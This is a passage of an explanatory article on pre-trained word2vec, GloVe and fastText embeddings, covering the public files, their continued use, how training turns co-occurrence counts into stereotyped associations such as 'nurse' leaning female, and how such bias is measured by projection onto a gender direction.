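# Pre-trained word embeddings (word2vec, GloVe, fastText) and the harmful associations they contain

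## What word embeddings are and which public files are in use

A word embedding is a table that gives each word in a vocabulary a list of numbers, often 300 of them, called its word vector. A program computes these numbers from a large body of text, called a corpus, so that words with similar uses get similar vectors. Software that searches, sorts or labels text can then compare vectors instead of spellings, and can treat "doctor" and "physician" as similar even though their spellings are very different.

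Three methods of making word embeddings became standard in the 2010s: word2vec, which Google released in 2013; GloVe, from Stanford University in 2014; and fastText, from Facebook (now Meta). The developers published pre-trained embeddings along with their software, so users need neither a corpus nor a training run. People still download these files. Researchers later found that words for women, for racial and religious minorities and for older people are often closer in the embeddings to stereotyped or unpleasant terms than words for other groups are. This closeness is a harmful association if it can hurt members of the group when a system uses the embeddings.

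### Why words in similar surroundings get similar vectors

All three methods depend on the distributional hypothesis, the idea that the contexts in which a word appears capture its meaning (Grave, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2018, *Learning Word Vectors for 157 Languages*). The linguist J. R. Firth expressed it in 1957 as "you shall know a word by the company it keeps" (quoted in Barenholtz, 2026, *World Properties without World Models*).

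A toy case shows how this works. Suppose someone counts how often three words appear near "ripe", near "buy" and near "software" in a small corpus, and gets these (invented) figures:

| | near "ripe" | near "buy" | near "software" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cherry | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| plum | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| laptop | 1 | 4 | 8 |

Each row is already a word vector, with three numbers instead of 300. Researchers mostly compare two rows using cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors when they are drawn as arrows from the same point. It equals the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by the product of the two arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers.

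cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (|a| × |b|)

The cherry arrow has length √(64 + 16 + 1) = 9, and the plum arrow has length √(36 + 9 + 4) = 7. Their products add up to 48 + 12 + 2 = 62, so the cosine is 62/63, or about 0.98. For cherry and laptop, the products add up to 8 + 16 + 8 = 32 and both lengths are 9, so the cosine is 32/81, or about 0.40. It is not zero because people buy both. Dividing by length keeps word frequency from affecting the score. If the corpus mentioned plums ten times as often in the same surroundings, the plum row would be 60, 30, 20, and its cosine with cherry would still be 0.98.

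In a published embedding no single number stands for one context word. Training squeezes information about a huge number of contexts into a few hundred numbers, some of them negative, so cosines there can run from −1 to 1. On the download page for Google's *word2vec*, the nearest words to "france" are "spain" at 0.679, "belgium" at 0.666 and "netherlands" at 0.652. (The column heading there is "Cosine distance", which is confusing, since higher means closer.)

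Word embeddings encode a surprising amount of information about the world, drawn from which words appear near each other. Barenholtz took tens of thousands of place names, averaged the static vectors of the words in each name, and fitted a linear formula to predict latitude and longitude from the averages. On places held out from the fitting, the formula accounted for 50 to 59 percent of the variation. The vectors were trained without maps, and the predictions worked because places in the same region share vocabulary about language, culture and weather. Social patterns probably get into the vectors the same way.

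Words with close vectors don't always have similar meanings, though. In *A New Pair of GloVes*, Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025) compared cosines with human ratings of similarity. For one of their embeddings, the ten worst mismatches were all pairs of near-opposites, such as "agree" and "argue", whose vectors were close together because opposites appear in the same kinds of sentence. Similarly, a high cosine between a group's name and an insult is evidence that the two appear in similar contexts in the corpus, but it doesn't show whether the writers meant the insult, quoted it or objected to it.

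The differences between vectors also carry information. The Stanford NLP Group, which distributes GloVe, expects "man" minus "woman", "king" minus "queen" and "brother" minus "sister" to be roughly equal. Google's page gives the best-known example, in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" produces a vector close to "queen". Researchers who study bias use the same arithmetic to examine harmful associations.

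### Static and contextual vectors

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText produce static embeddings, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. Barenholtz's example is "sharp", which has the same vector in *a sharp pain* and *a sharp suit*. Language models from about 2018 on instead compute contextual vectors, a new one for each occurrence of a word. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, notes that a contextual model can distinguish the river sense of "bank" from the financial one.

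A static embedding combines all of a word's senses in one vector, which matters for the study of stereotypes. The vector for "black" or "white" mixes the colour with the group of people, and the vector for lower-case "rose" mixes a flower, a verb and a woman's name. But a single fixed vector is also convenient to measure. *Computational conceptual history of scientific concepts* (2026) notes that, in historical research, static vectors make it fairly straightforward to compare a word's main use in one period with its use in another, but blur words that have several senses.

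### The files

The table below lists the main public embeddings. A token is one occurrence of a word or punctuation mark in the corpus, so a word that occurs a thousand times counts as a thousand tokens but one vocabulary entry. The fastText figures come from Facebook's *English word vectors* and, for the multilingual set, from Grave and colleagues.

| Embedding | Publisher and year | Corpus | Tokens | Vocabulary |
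|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec Google News | Google, 2013 | Part of Google News | about 100 billion | 3 million words and phrases |
| GloVe 6B | Stanford NLP Group, 2014 | Wikipedia 2014 and Gigaword 5 | 6 billion | 400,000 |
| GloVe 42B | Stanford NLP Group, 2014 | Common Crawl | 42 billion | 1.9 million |
| GloVe 840B | Stanford NLP Group, 2014 | Common Crawl | 840 billion | 2.2 million |
| GloVe Twitter | Stanford NLP Group, 2014 | 2 billion tweets | 27 billion | 1.2 million |
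| fastText wiki-news | Facebook, 2017 | Wikipedia 2017, UMBC web text, news | 16 billion | 1 million |
| fastText crawl | Facebook, 2017 | Common Crawl | 600 billion | 2 million |
| fastText, 157 languages | Grave and colleagues, 2018 | Common Crawl and Wikipedia | web text: 1.9 billion (Hindi) to 103 billion (Russian), among 12 languages with counts | 1.9 million (Hindi) to 19.8 million (German), same 12 languages |
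| GloVe 2024 Wikipedia + Gigaword | Carlson and colleagues, July 2025 | Wikipedia 2024 and Gigaword 5 | 11.9 billion | 1.29 million |
| GloVe 2024 Dolma | Carlson and colleagues, July 2025 | Web pages, Reddit, books | 220 billion | 1.2 million |

Gigaword is a collection of English newswire from between four and seven international outlets, written from 1994 to 2010. Common Crawl is a non-profit organisation that copies web pages in bulk and gives the copies away. To clean their Common Crawl text for training, Grave and colleagues sorted it by language, kept only lines of more than 100 characters, and deleted duplicates, which removed 37 percent of the material. None of the steps they describe filters text for its content.

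The older files are poorly documented. Google's page does not give the dates or news outlets of the 100 billion words its vectors were trained on. The training settings were so hard to find that Cultural Cartography, a site that packages the vectors for the statistics language R, reconstructs them from a message that word2vec's lead developer, Tomas Mikolov, posted in an online discussion group. Carlson and colleagues acknowledge that the 2014 GloVe models lacked careful documentation of data versions and preprocessing, and give this as one reason for making new ones.

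The new GloVe vectors are based on older text than their "2024" label suggests. Wikipedia had roughly doubled in size since 2014, so the GloVe team included two copies of Gigaword to restore the balance. As a result, newswire from 2010 or earlier makes up about 74 percent of the text behind the Wikipedia and Gigaword vectors. The Dolma vectors draw on more recent writing, nearly a third of it from Reddit by the team's token counts.

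The new Wikipedia and Gigaword set has vectors for "nonbinary", "latinx", "bipoc", "lgbtqia" and "transwoman", which the 2014 version lacks. Earlier studies that used the 2014 file could not measure associations with these words, which accounts for part of what they left out about these groups.

Coverage is also uneven across languages. Besides the 157-language set, the fastText developers released vectors for 294 languages trained only on Wikipedia. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) calls these vectors an important resource, but one that is often of lower quality for languages with little text. Hindi Wikipedia held only about 40 million tokens in 2017. Even with web text added, the Hindi vectors solved 32 percent of a set of word analogies, compared with an average of 67 percent across ten languages.

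### Why an old file keeps its associations

A published embedding is a fixed list of numbers. It does not keep learning, and nobody updates it in the background as a company might update a chatbot. A bias that researchers measured in the Google News or GloVe vectors in 2017 is therefore identical in the copy that someone downloads today.

In *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation*, Degli Esposti and Montemurro (2026) used the version of GloVe 6B with 300 numbers per word to study literary and scientific texts. They verified the file by its SHA-256 checksum, a digital fingerprint that changes if any part of the file does. File sizes are weaker evidence that two copies are the same, but they also agree. A data archive from April 2020, *Data from: Wide range screening of algorithmic bias in word embedding models*, holds a copy of the GloVe 6B download at 862 megabytes,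 while Stanford lists it at 822. These are the same size in different units, since 862 million bytes make 822 megabytes when a megabyte means 1,048,576 bytes.

Others also redistribute the files, often without the original page. The software company MathWorks offers the 16-billion-token fastText vectors as an add-on for its MATLAB program, *Text Analytics Toolbox Model for fastText English 16 Billion Token Word Embedding*. It updated the package in January 2026, but the vectors are still those that *Advances in Pre-Training Distributed Word Representations* (Mikolov, Grave and colleagues, 2017) presented. Stanford still offers the older GloVe vectors on the same page as the 2025 release, and existing programs keep loading whichever file their developers chose.

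### Who still uses static embeddings

For *Tracing the Evolution of Word Embedding Techniques in Natural Language Processing*, Nguyen, Sai and Nguyen (2026) collected 149 papers that introduced or improved an embedding method. The number published each year peaked in 2020, then fell steeply as researchers shifted their attention to large language models.

Use has outlasted that interest, largely because fetching a static vector takes only a table lookup, with no neural network to run. *SwiftEmbed* (2025) states that transformer models, the type behind today's chatbots, cannot answer many simultaneous users in under five milliseconds without specialised hardware. *Static Word Embeddings for Sentence Semantic Representation* (2025) accepts some loss of accuracy to make jobs such as finding similar content among billions of social media posts practical on ordinary processors. *StaRSE* (2026),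 a paper on Russian sentence embeddings, adds memory use and indexing overhead as reasons. However, all three papers concern a newer generation of static tables, many of which derive their numbers from a transformer model. The papers are therefore good evidence that demand for the static format persists, but only weak evidence about the files in the table above.

The evidence that the older files are still in use is more scattered. Carlson and colleagues justify their new GloVe vectors by citing continued use in languages or fields with little data, in programs that must use little computing power, and in research that needs interpretable models. Facebook advertises fastText as software for ordinary hardware, with models that users can shrink to fit a mobile device. NeuML, a small software firm, repackaged the fastText wiki-news vectors as *FastText StaticVectors model*, which had a modest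 1,255 downloads in a month in mid-2026. The download count doesn't show whether the vectors were used in a student exercise or a product.

The most consequential recorded use is in recruitment. According to *Schizophrenia more employable than depression*, a psychiatric study from January 2025, developers frequently use GloVe and word2vec to parse résumés and recommend jobs. The study used a downloaded copy of GloVe without adjusting it. It describes the training data as 200 million words of Wikipedia, which matches none of the files Stanford lists, so even careful users can be unsure which file they have.

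Social scientists, by contrast, use static embeddings to study the associations themselves. Kohler and Mill (2025), in *Cultural differences in the beauty premium*, used pre-trained fastText vectors in 68 languages to measure whether words for beauty lie closer to words for success than to words for failure. A survey on that scale would have been very expensive, and they name low cost as an advantage of the method. *Semantic similarity across languages reflects neurocognitive dimensions shaped by climate* uses the same family of fastText vectors to compare concepts between languages. Such projects often can't train their own contextual models. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026), a study of New Zealand English built on word2vec, describes the computing resources required as "a substantial barrier".

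An embedding that accurately records how a society writes about women is useful to sociologists, but the same associations make it a poor component for a program that ranks job applicants.

### What the distributors tell users

The original download pages for these files describe the format in some detail but don't mention bias. Stanford's page covers the corpora, file sizes, licence and geometry of the vectors. It uses "man" and "woman" to explain vector differences without mentioning that the same differences pick up stereotypes. Google's page includes the "king" and "queen" arithmetic and a disclaimer that the project is not a Google product and is "released for research purposes only". This disclaimer is the nearest thing to a caution on any of the original pages, but it concerns the status of the software. Facebook's two pages don't mention social groups. The page for the English vectors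 gives the sources, the file format, a loading script and a citation, and *Word vectors for 157 languages* adds training settings and a tool for shrinking the vectors.

Model cards, the short documentation files that hosting sites show beside a download, came later. Meta's *fasttext-en-vectors* card dates from June 2023, more than five years after the paper on the English vectors, when many users already had the files. Hugging Face's *Word2Vec*, the card for a community copy of the Google News vectors, is 688 bytes long. It gives the size of the corpus and the vocabulary and links to the original papers, but it is wrongly tagged "glove" and does not mention bias.

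The 2025 GloVe release came after researchers had been publishing on bias in these files for almost a decade, but none of its official tests measures social bias. Carlson and colleagues tested whether the vectors complete analogies, whether cosines agree with human judgements of similarity, and whether a program using the vectors can recognise the names of people, places and organisations in text. The new vectors roughly matched the old on analogies, did somewhat worse on similarity, and did better at recognising names in recent and non-Western news. In one example, a program using the old vectors labelled the politician Bolsonaro as a place, while a program using the new ones labelled him as a person. They recommend the vectors for uses such as chatbots, but a developer choosing between the 2014 and 2025 files has no official figures on which contains stronger stereotypes.

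### Stereotypes and two kinds of harm

A stereotype is a generalisation about a social group. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, separate two components. The first is a statistical expectation that members of the group tend to have some feature, which a census or survey can sometimes check. The second is a judgement of worth, such as that one group is superior to another, which no data set can settle. An embedding can contain both. The link between "nurse" and "she" can be compared with employment figures, which may or may not match its strength, but there are no such figures for a link between an ethnic group's names and words for unpleasant things. Many links between groups and other words are harmless, such as the one between "queen" and "woman", which is part of the definition of "queen".

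Representational harm occurs when a system demeans or misdescribes a group. A search tool that suggested insults as related terms for a religion would cause this harm even if no one lost money or an opportunity. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds something from people because of their group, such as a job interview, a loan, a service or attention. A ranking can withhold attention by placing some applicants on a page that no recruiter opens.

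An embedding can cause allocative harm only if a downstream system (a program that takes the word vectors as input) lets a harmful association influence a decision. A résumé screener could do this if it scored applicants by the cosine similarity between the words in their résumés and those in a job advertisement. Representational harm requires less, since showing someone a list of nearest neighbours may be enough.

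## How training turns word counts into associations

Word2vec, GloVe and fastText all learn from pairs of words that appear near each other. A program moves through the corpus one word at a time and pairs each word (the centre word) with every word within a few places to its left or right (its context words). Suppose a small corpus yields 1,000,000 pairs. "Nurse" is the centre word in 1,000 of them, while "she" is the context word in 20,000 and "he" in 40,000. "Nurse" is paired with "she" 60 times and with "he" 20 times. The three methods convert counts like these into angles between vectors in different ways, but their results are similar.

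### Pointwise mutual information

Comparing 60 with 20 understates the difference, since "he" is twice as common as "she" in this corpus. If words fell at random, "nurse" would meet "she" 1,000 × 20,000 / 1,000,000 = 20 times and "he" 40 times. So it meets "she" three times as often as chance predicts, and "he" half as often. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of this ratio:

PMI(w, c) = log [ (meetings of w and c × all pairs) / (pairs with w × pairs with c) ]

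| | "nurse" with "she" | "nurse" with "he" |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings in the corpus | 60 | 20 |
| Meetings expected by chance | 20 | 40 |
| Ratio | 3 | 0.5 |
| PMI, base-2 logarithm | 1.58 | −1 |
| PMI, natural logarithm | 1.10 | −0.69 |

A PMI of zero means that two words appear together as often as expected by chance. The base of the logarithm only sets the units, and the training formulas below use natural logarithms. With natural logarithms, the difference between the PMI of "nurse" with "she" and with "he" is 1.10 + 0.69 = 1.79, the logarithm of 6. This means that, after adjusting for how common each pronoun is, "nurse" is six times as likely to appear near "she" as near "he".

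Real text has a smaller gap in the same direction. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, counted how often words appeared within ten places of each other in a 2014 copy of English Wikipedia. "Nurse" was 3.7 times as likely to appear near eight female words (such as "she", "woman" and "daughter") as near the eight male equivalents.

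### Word2vec: telling real pairs from random ones

*Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov et al., 2013) introduced skip-gram with negative sampling, the best-understood version of word2vec. This method gives every word two vectors, a word vector for when it is the centre word and a context vector for when it is a neighbour.

Skip-gram's original task is to predict the context words from the centre word. Computing one such probability exactly takes a sum over the whole vocabulary, which can mean millions of terms at every step. Negative sampling replaces this with an easier task. For each real pair (w, c), the program draws k context words at random, c₁ to c_k, and adjusts the vectors to increase

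log σ(w·c) + log σ(−w·c₁) + … + log σ(−w·c_k)

Here w·c is the dot product (the cosine formula without its division by length), and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts any number to a probability between 0 and 1. The first term grows as the two vectors of a real pair align, and the other terms grow as the centre word's vector turns away from those of the random words. Mikolov and colleagues found that 5 to 20 random words were useful for small corpora and that as few as 2 to 5 were enough for large ones.

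With k = 5, the 1,000 pairs that have "nurse" at the centre bring 5,000 random draws with them. If the draws follow word frequency, 2 percent of them (100) will be "she" and 4 percent (200) will be "he". Training therefore presents "nurse" with "she" 60 times as a real pair and about 100 times as a fake one. Writing x for the dot product of their vectors, the part of the objective that depends on this pair is

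60 × log σ(x) + 100 × log σ(−x)

This is largest when σ(x) = 60/160 = 0.375, so x = −0.51. For "he", the maximum is at σ(x) = 20/220, or about 0.09, so x = −2.30.

Both values are the PMI minus the logarithm of 5: 1.10 − 1.61 = −0.51 and −0.69 − 1.61 = −2.30. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, proved that this holds for every pair of words at the optimum, provided the vectors are long enough:

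w·c = PMI(w, c) − log k

Skip-gram factorises a huge table of PMI values, though nobody designed it to do this. It finds two smaller tables, one of word vectors and one of context vectors, whose products reproduce the values in the original table.

Subtracting log k lowers every dot product equally, so the gap between the pronouns is still 1.79. The position of the "nurse" vector now encodes the stereotype, because 1.79 is its dot product with the difference between the two context vectors ("she" minus "he"). A word with the same PMI for both pronouns would score zero, and a word with a higher PMI for "he" would score below zero.

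The published software draws random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, rather than to the frequency itself. Mikolov and colleagues chose this power because it worked best in their tests. As a result, frequent words make up a smaller share of the random words, and the ratio in the example falls from 6 to about 5.

A larger caveat is that Levy and Goldberg's proof covers only skip-gram. According to *GloVe* (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), Google made the Google News vectors, the most studied file, with word2vec's other version, the continuous bag of words, which predicts the centre word from its neighbours. The PMI formula is therefore an unproven guide to what training does for that file.

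### GloVe: fitting the counts directly

GloVe begins by counting. One pass through the corpus fills a table X, in which the entry Xᵢⱼ records how often words i and j meet. Training then looks for vectors and constants that make the following sum as small as possible:

J = Σ f(Xᵢⱼ) × (wᵢ·cⱼ + bᵢ + bⱼ − log Xᵢⱼ)²

The constants bᵢ and bⱼ are called "bias terms", but they have nothing to do with prejudice. They give each word its own baseline, so the dot product doesn't have to account for the word's overall frequency. The weight f is (X/100)^(3/4) for counts below 100 and 1 otherwise. For "nurse", it is 0.68 with "she" and 0.30 with "he", so an error on the "she" entry is weighted more than twice as heavily as an equal error on the "he" entry.

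The logarithms of 60 and 20 differ by 1.10. But "he" is twice as frequent as "she", so its constant can be larger by 0.69 (the logarithm of 2), and the dot products then differ by 1.79, as before. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan (2015), in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, observed that if every constant equalled the logarithm of its word's frequency, GloVe would come very close to factorising PMI. GloVe learns the constants instead, so the match is looser. It also skips pairs of words that never occur together, whereas word2vec's random draws include many of these pairs, and training pushes their vectors apart.

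Pennington and colleagues derived this formula from ratios of co-occurrence probabilities. In their 6-billion-token corpus, "solid" was 8.9 times as likely to appear near "ice" as near "steam", and "gas" only 0.085 times as likely. "Water" and "fashion", which don't distinguish the two, had ratios near 1. They wanted the difference between the vectors for "ice" and "steam" to encode such ratios. The same method applies to "she" and "he", with "nurse" in place of "solid" and a ratio of 6. It therefore produces a direction from "he" to "she", with occupations spread out along it.

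Valentini and colleagues trained skip-gram and GloVe on their Wikipedia text and correlated the gender lean of occupation words with the share of women in those occupations in the United States. The correlations were 0.71 for both embeddings and 0.69 for plain PMI from the same text, which suggests that most of this signal is already in the counts. Counts also matter in newer transformer language models, where corpus-wide averages are enough to describe much of the path a model follows early in training, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026).

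### fastText: building words from pieces

The original fastText method keeps skip-gram's objective but builds each word's vector from parts of the word. In *Enriching Word Vectors with Subword Information* (2016), Bojanowski, Grave and colleagues put a marker at each end of a word, took every sequence of three to six characters from the result, and gave each sequence its own vector. The word's vector is the sum of these vectors and a vector for the whole word.

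"Nurse" becomes "<nurse>", which contains fourteen such sequences, from "<nu" to "nurse>". The dot product of "nurse" with "she" has the same target as before, but "nurse" is now represented by the sum of fifteen vectors, one for each sequence and one for the whole word. Training adjusts all fifteen whenever "nurse" appears near "she". Ten of the fourteen sequences also occur in "nursery", and six occur in "purse", so training on "nurse" also changes the vectors of words that are merely spelled similarly.

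This sharing matters most for rare words, which have few contexts of their own. Bojanowski and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "english-born" included "british-born" and "polish-born" in fastText, but "most-capped" and "ex-scotland" in ordinary skip-gram. FastText can also build a vector for a word that never appears in the corpus.

For a rare personal name, the benefit is less clear. The Indian name "Manisha" ends in the same five characters as "Aisha" and "Keisha" ("isha>", where ">" marks the end of the word). If "Manisha" is rare in the corpus, its fastText vector will depend a good deal on what people wrote about women named Aisha and Keisha. Word2vec and GloVe would leave out a sufficiently rare name, so a program using them would have no associations or other information about it.

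Endings have a similar effect. "Waitress", "actress" and "hostess" mostly appear in female contexts, and the sequence "ess>" picks up some of that association. A rare word such as "aviatress" would then lean female from its spelling alone, which in this case is correct. But "ess>" also ends "kindness", "business" and "process", and even "tress>", at the six-character limit, ends "mattress" and "fortress". Each sequence has a single vector for all these uses, which weakens the female association and could pass some of it to words that have no gender.

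For common words the leak is probably small, because training on their own contexts corrects it. Even so, a word's ending can strongly affect its vector. Bojanowski and colleagues left out one character sequence at a time to see which changed a word's vector most, and "ness>" was among the top three for both "kindness" and "politeness". On English analogies, using character sequences raised accuracy on grammatical questions from 70 to 75 percent but slightly lowered accuracy on questions of meaning, to 78 percent.

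In their 2017 paper on Facebook's English vectors, Mikolov and colleagues describe a variant that adds the *average* of the character-sequence vectors to the word's own vector. This gives the word's own vector as much weight as all the character-sequence vectors combined, which should reduce the influence of spelling on common words.

### How words become close without meeting

The formulas so far relate a word vector to a context vector. People who download word2vec files usually get only the word vectors and compare them with each other, so the 60 co-occurrences of "nurse" and "she" affect the result indirectly, through the words that appear near both. Researchers call direct co-occurrence a first-order association. A second-order association arises when two words appear near the same other words, whether or not they ever appear near each other.

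Two more invented words show how this works. Like "nurse", each is the centre word in 1,000 pairs, and the three words are never paired with each other.

| | Meets "she" | Meets "he" | PMI with "she" (base 2) | PMI with "he" (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 60 | 20 | 1.58 | −1 |
| receptionist | 40 | 20 | 1 | −1 |
| captain | 10 | 80 | −1 | 1 |

If we treat the last two columns as two-number vectors, the cosine between "nurse" and "receptionist" is 0.98, and between "nurse" and "captain" it is −0.98. In a real embedding, thousands of other contexts would make these figures less extreme. "Nurse" and "she" become close in the same way, because both often appear near words like "her", "mother" and "pregnant".

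GloVe's published vectors mix the two kinds of association, because Pennington and colleagues add each word's context vector to its word vector. Levy and colleagues expanded the cosine of two such sums. Two of the resulting terms compare the neighbours of the two words, and the other two measure how often the words appear near each other. Direct co-occurrence therefore affects cosine similarity more in GloVe than in word2vec.

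In 2014 Levy and Goldberg knew of no formal proof that skip-gram gives similar vectors to words in similar contexts. Schlechtweg, Oguz and Schulte im Walde (2019), in *Second-order Co-occurrence Sensitivity of Skip-Gram with Negative Sampling*, tested the model on artificial data and found that it is also sensitive to second-order co-occurrence. They created groups of ten words, controlled what the words in each group had in common, and measured the cosine distance between word vectors (1 minus the cosine, so 0 means the same direction).

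| What the words had in common | Distance in a PMI table | Distance in skip-gram |
|---|---|---|
| The same neighbours | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Different neighbours, which had the same neighbours in turn | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.79 |

In an experiment, skip-gram gave identical directions to words that shared only their neighbours' neighbours, while a plain PMI table showed no link between them. An example from real text is "Communist Party" and "British Government". "Party" and "Government" may have few neighbours in common, but "Communist" and "British" both appear before words like "authorities". Training makes the context vectors of "Communist" and "British" similar, which in turn makes the vectors of "Party" and "Government" more similar. Real words overlap in messier ways, so the effect must be weaker outside the experiment. Still, it means that a job title can become associated with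 women without ever appearing near "she", and that deleting the sentences where two words appear together won't necessarily remove the association between them.

### Why "nurse" leans female when people write "male nurse"

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker*, noticed that "nurse" is closer to female words in the Google News vectors even though the phrase "male nurse" is several times more frequent than "female nurse". Those counts alone would suggest that nursing is the more masculine occupation. Similarly, "female quarterback" is many times more frequent than "male quarterback".

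The phrases are an example of reporting bias, the mismatch between how often something happens and how often people write about it. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) illustrates it with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" occurred 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times, while "was late" outnumbered "was on time" by fifteen to one. Writers leave out what readers already expect, so they mention a pencil's colour if it is blue but not if it is yellow.

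In the same way, a writer adds "male" to "nurse" because the reader would otherwise picture a woman. When the nurse is a woman, the writer just puts "nurse" and then uses "she" and "her". The training algorithm can learn the association between nurses and women from those pronouns, even though the noun phrase doesn't state it. Bolukbasi and colleagues credited second-order training with overcoming the reporting bias.

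That is only part of the explanation, because direct counts also lean female once they include pronouns, which are far more common than the conspicuous phrase "male nurse". Valentini and colleagues included "male" and "female" in their word lists and still found the ratio of 3.7. If "nurse" in the invented corpus also appeared near "male" 8 times and "female" twice, the totals would be 62 appearances near female words and 28 near male ones.

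Rekabsaz, West and colleagues (2018) show second-order association, which comes from shared neighbours, in *Measuring Societal Biases in Text Corpora via First-Order Co-occurrence*. They used a skip-gram model of Wikipedia to reconstruct how strongly each word goes with each possible neighbour, then listed the shared neighbours that did most to bring "nurse" closer to one gender. These were "midwife", "matron", "nursing" and "Filipina" on the female side, and "enlisted", "surgeon" and "sergeant" on the male side. They regard neighbours like "midwife" as noise in a measurement of gender, since the word also describes a job. But comparing the vectors can't leave such words out, so "nurse" is near "she" partly because both are near "midwife".

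Reporting bias affects other groups too, and second-order training doesn't always counteract it. Newspapers report murders but not everyday events such as people breathing. If a newspaper mentions a religious minority mainly when covering attacks, the group's name will have a high PMI with words for violence, regardless of how most of its members behave. Gordon and Van Durme mention Cyc, a database of common knowledge, which once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous because it held information only about famous people from that time.

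### What the settings change

The settings chosen when training an embedding can matter more than the choice of algorithm. When Levy and colleagues tuned four methods over similar sets of options, no method had a consistent advantage. People who use a published embedding file are relying on the settings chosen by whoever trained it.

**Window size** determines which words count as neighbours. Pennington and colleagues used ten words on each side and found that small windows favour grammar, while larger ones capture more of the meaning. Window size also affects which words become associated with a gender. In "The nurse told the doctor that she was tired", "she" is two words from "doctor" and five from "nurse", so a window of two links "she" to "doctor" but not "nurse", while a window of five links it to both. GloVe and word2vec both give closer pairs more weight, regardless of whom "she" refers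 to. GloVe weights a pair by one over its distance, so "doctor" gets 1/2 and "nurse" gets 1/5. Word2vec with a window of five gives them 4/5 and 1/5 on average.

Word2vec also deletes many occurrences of very frequent words before it forms pairs. Under Mikolov and colleagues' 2013 formula, a word that makes up 2 percent of the text loses about 98 percent of its occurrences. The deletions bring the remaining words closer together, so a window of five can reach words that were originally more than five words away.

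**Vector length** determines how closely the vectors can reproduce the PMI table. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on a 1.5-billion-token copy of Wikipedia with k = 5 and found that its objective was 36 percent away from the best possible value with 500 numbers per word, and 7 percent away with 1,000. Vectors of the common length, 300, therefore only approximate the table. The errors are mainly in rare pairs, because the objective gives frequent pairs more weight.

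Shorter vectors lose detail before they lose broad patterns, which probably include gender. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation. In its model, each word is a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as feminine or masculine and royal or not. Each attribute multiplies the word's chance of appearing near another word by its own factor. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each attribute adds its own fixed offset to the word's vector, which would explain why the "king" and "queen" arithmetic works.

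The strongest of these arrows appear even in vectors with few dimensions, and in tests on Wikipedia text, analogies began to work at that size. The arrows also remain when researchers remove the word pairs that express them from the corpus, such as "king" with "queen" and "man" with "woman". The gender pattern is spread across the statistics of the whole vocabulary, so it doesn't depend on a few sentences.

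Rare-word thresholds determine which words get a vector. Mikolov and colleagues dropped every word that occurred fewer than five times in a billion words of news, which left a vocabulary of 692,000 words. Pennington and colleagues kept a fixed number of the most frequent words. Names from small communities are among the words most likely to be excluded.

A threshold is useful because PMI is unreliable for rare words. If a name occurs five times as a context word in the invented corpus, and one of those times is beside "nurse", the number of co-occurrences expected by chance is 0.005. That one sentence therefore produces a ratio of 200 and a base-2 PMI of 7.6, compared with 1.58 for "she". Word2vec's 3/4 power and GloVe's weights both reduce the effect of such coincidences but don't eliminate it, and word frequency can still distort bias scores.

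### What the objectives cannot distinguish

The three objectives contain only counts, vectors and adjustable constants. Suppose that "actress" and "hysterical" each had the same counts as "nurse", with 60 of 1,000 pairs containing "she" and 20 containing "he". All three words would get the same targets for their dot products with the two pronouns. "Actress" is associated with "she" by definition, "nurse" partly because of who does the job, and "hysterical" because of an old prejudice about women. Training has no input that could distinguish these reasons. A denial such as "she is not a nurse" also adds one pairing of "she" and "nurse".

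Bolukbasi and colleagues had to supply the distinction themselves, by separating words that are gendered by definition, such as "brother" and "businesswoman", from all other words. They found that a flat boundary through the vector space divides the two sets fairly well, so the trained vectors do contain some information about the difference. But finding the boundary requires examples labelled by people, and "nurse" and "hysterical" belong on the same side of it because neither is gendered by definition.

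## How associations are measured and where the measures mislead

To compare associations between groups or between embeddings, researchers have to reduce hundreds of cosines to a single number, usually in one of two ways. Projection places words along a line that runs from male to female. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) compares two sets of words by their closeness to two sets of traits. Anyone can run either on a downloaded file in a few seconds, but either can produce a high score even when there is little association.

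### Projection on a gender direction

The simplest gender score for a word is its cosine similarity with "she" minus its cosine similarity with "he". A single pair is unreliable because words have other uses. For example, "man" is also a verb and an exclamation. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore combined ten pairs: she–he, her–his, woman–man, Mary–John, herself–himself, daughter–son, mother–father, gal–guy, girl–boy and female–male.

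Subtracting the male vector from the female one gives ten arrows. If gender were the only difference within each pair, the arrows would be parallel. They are not, because each pair has stereotypes and extra senses of its own, and because word counts in any finite corpus are partly random. Principal component analysis finds the best compromise. It chooses the arrow g, of length 1, that makes this sum as large as possible:

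(d₁·g)² + (d₂·g)² + … + (d₁₀·g)²

Here d₁ to d₁₀ are the ten differences, and each dot product measures how far a difference extends along g. The resulting g is the gender direction. In the Google News vectors, it accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, far more than any direction at right angles to it. No direction stood out as clearly for ten random vectors, so the gender direction is a real feature of the file, not a by-product of the calculation.

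A word's projection is its cosine with g, which is positive for words that lean female and negative for words that lean male. To score a whole embedding, Bolukbasi and colleagues take a list N of words that ought to be neutral, such as job titles, and compute

DirectBias = (1/|N|) × Σ |cos(w, g)|^c

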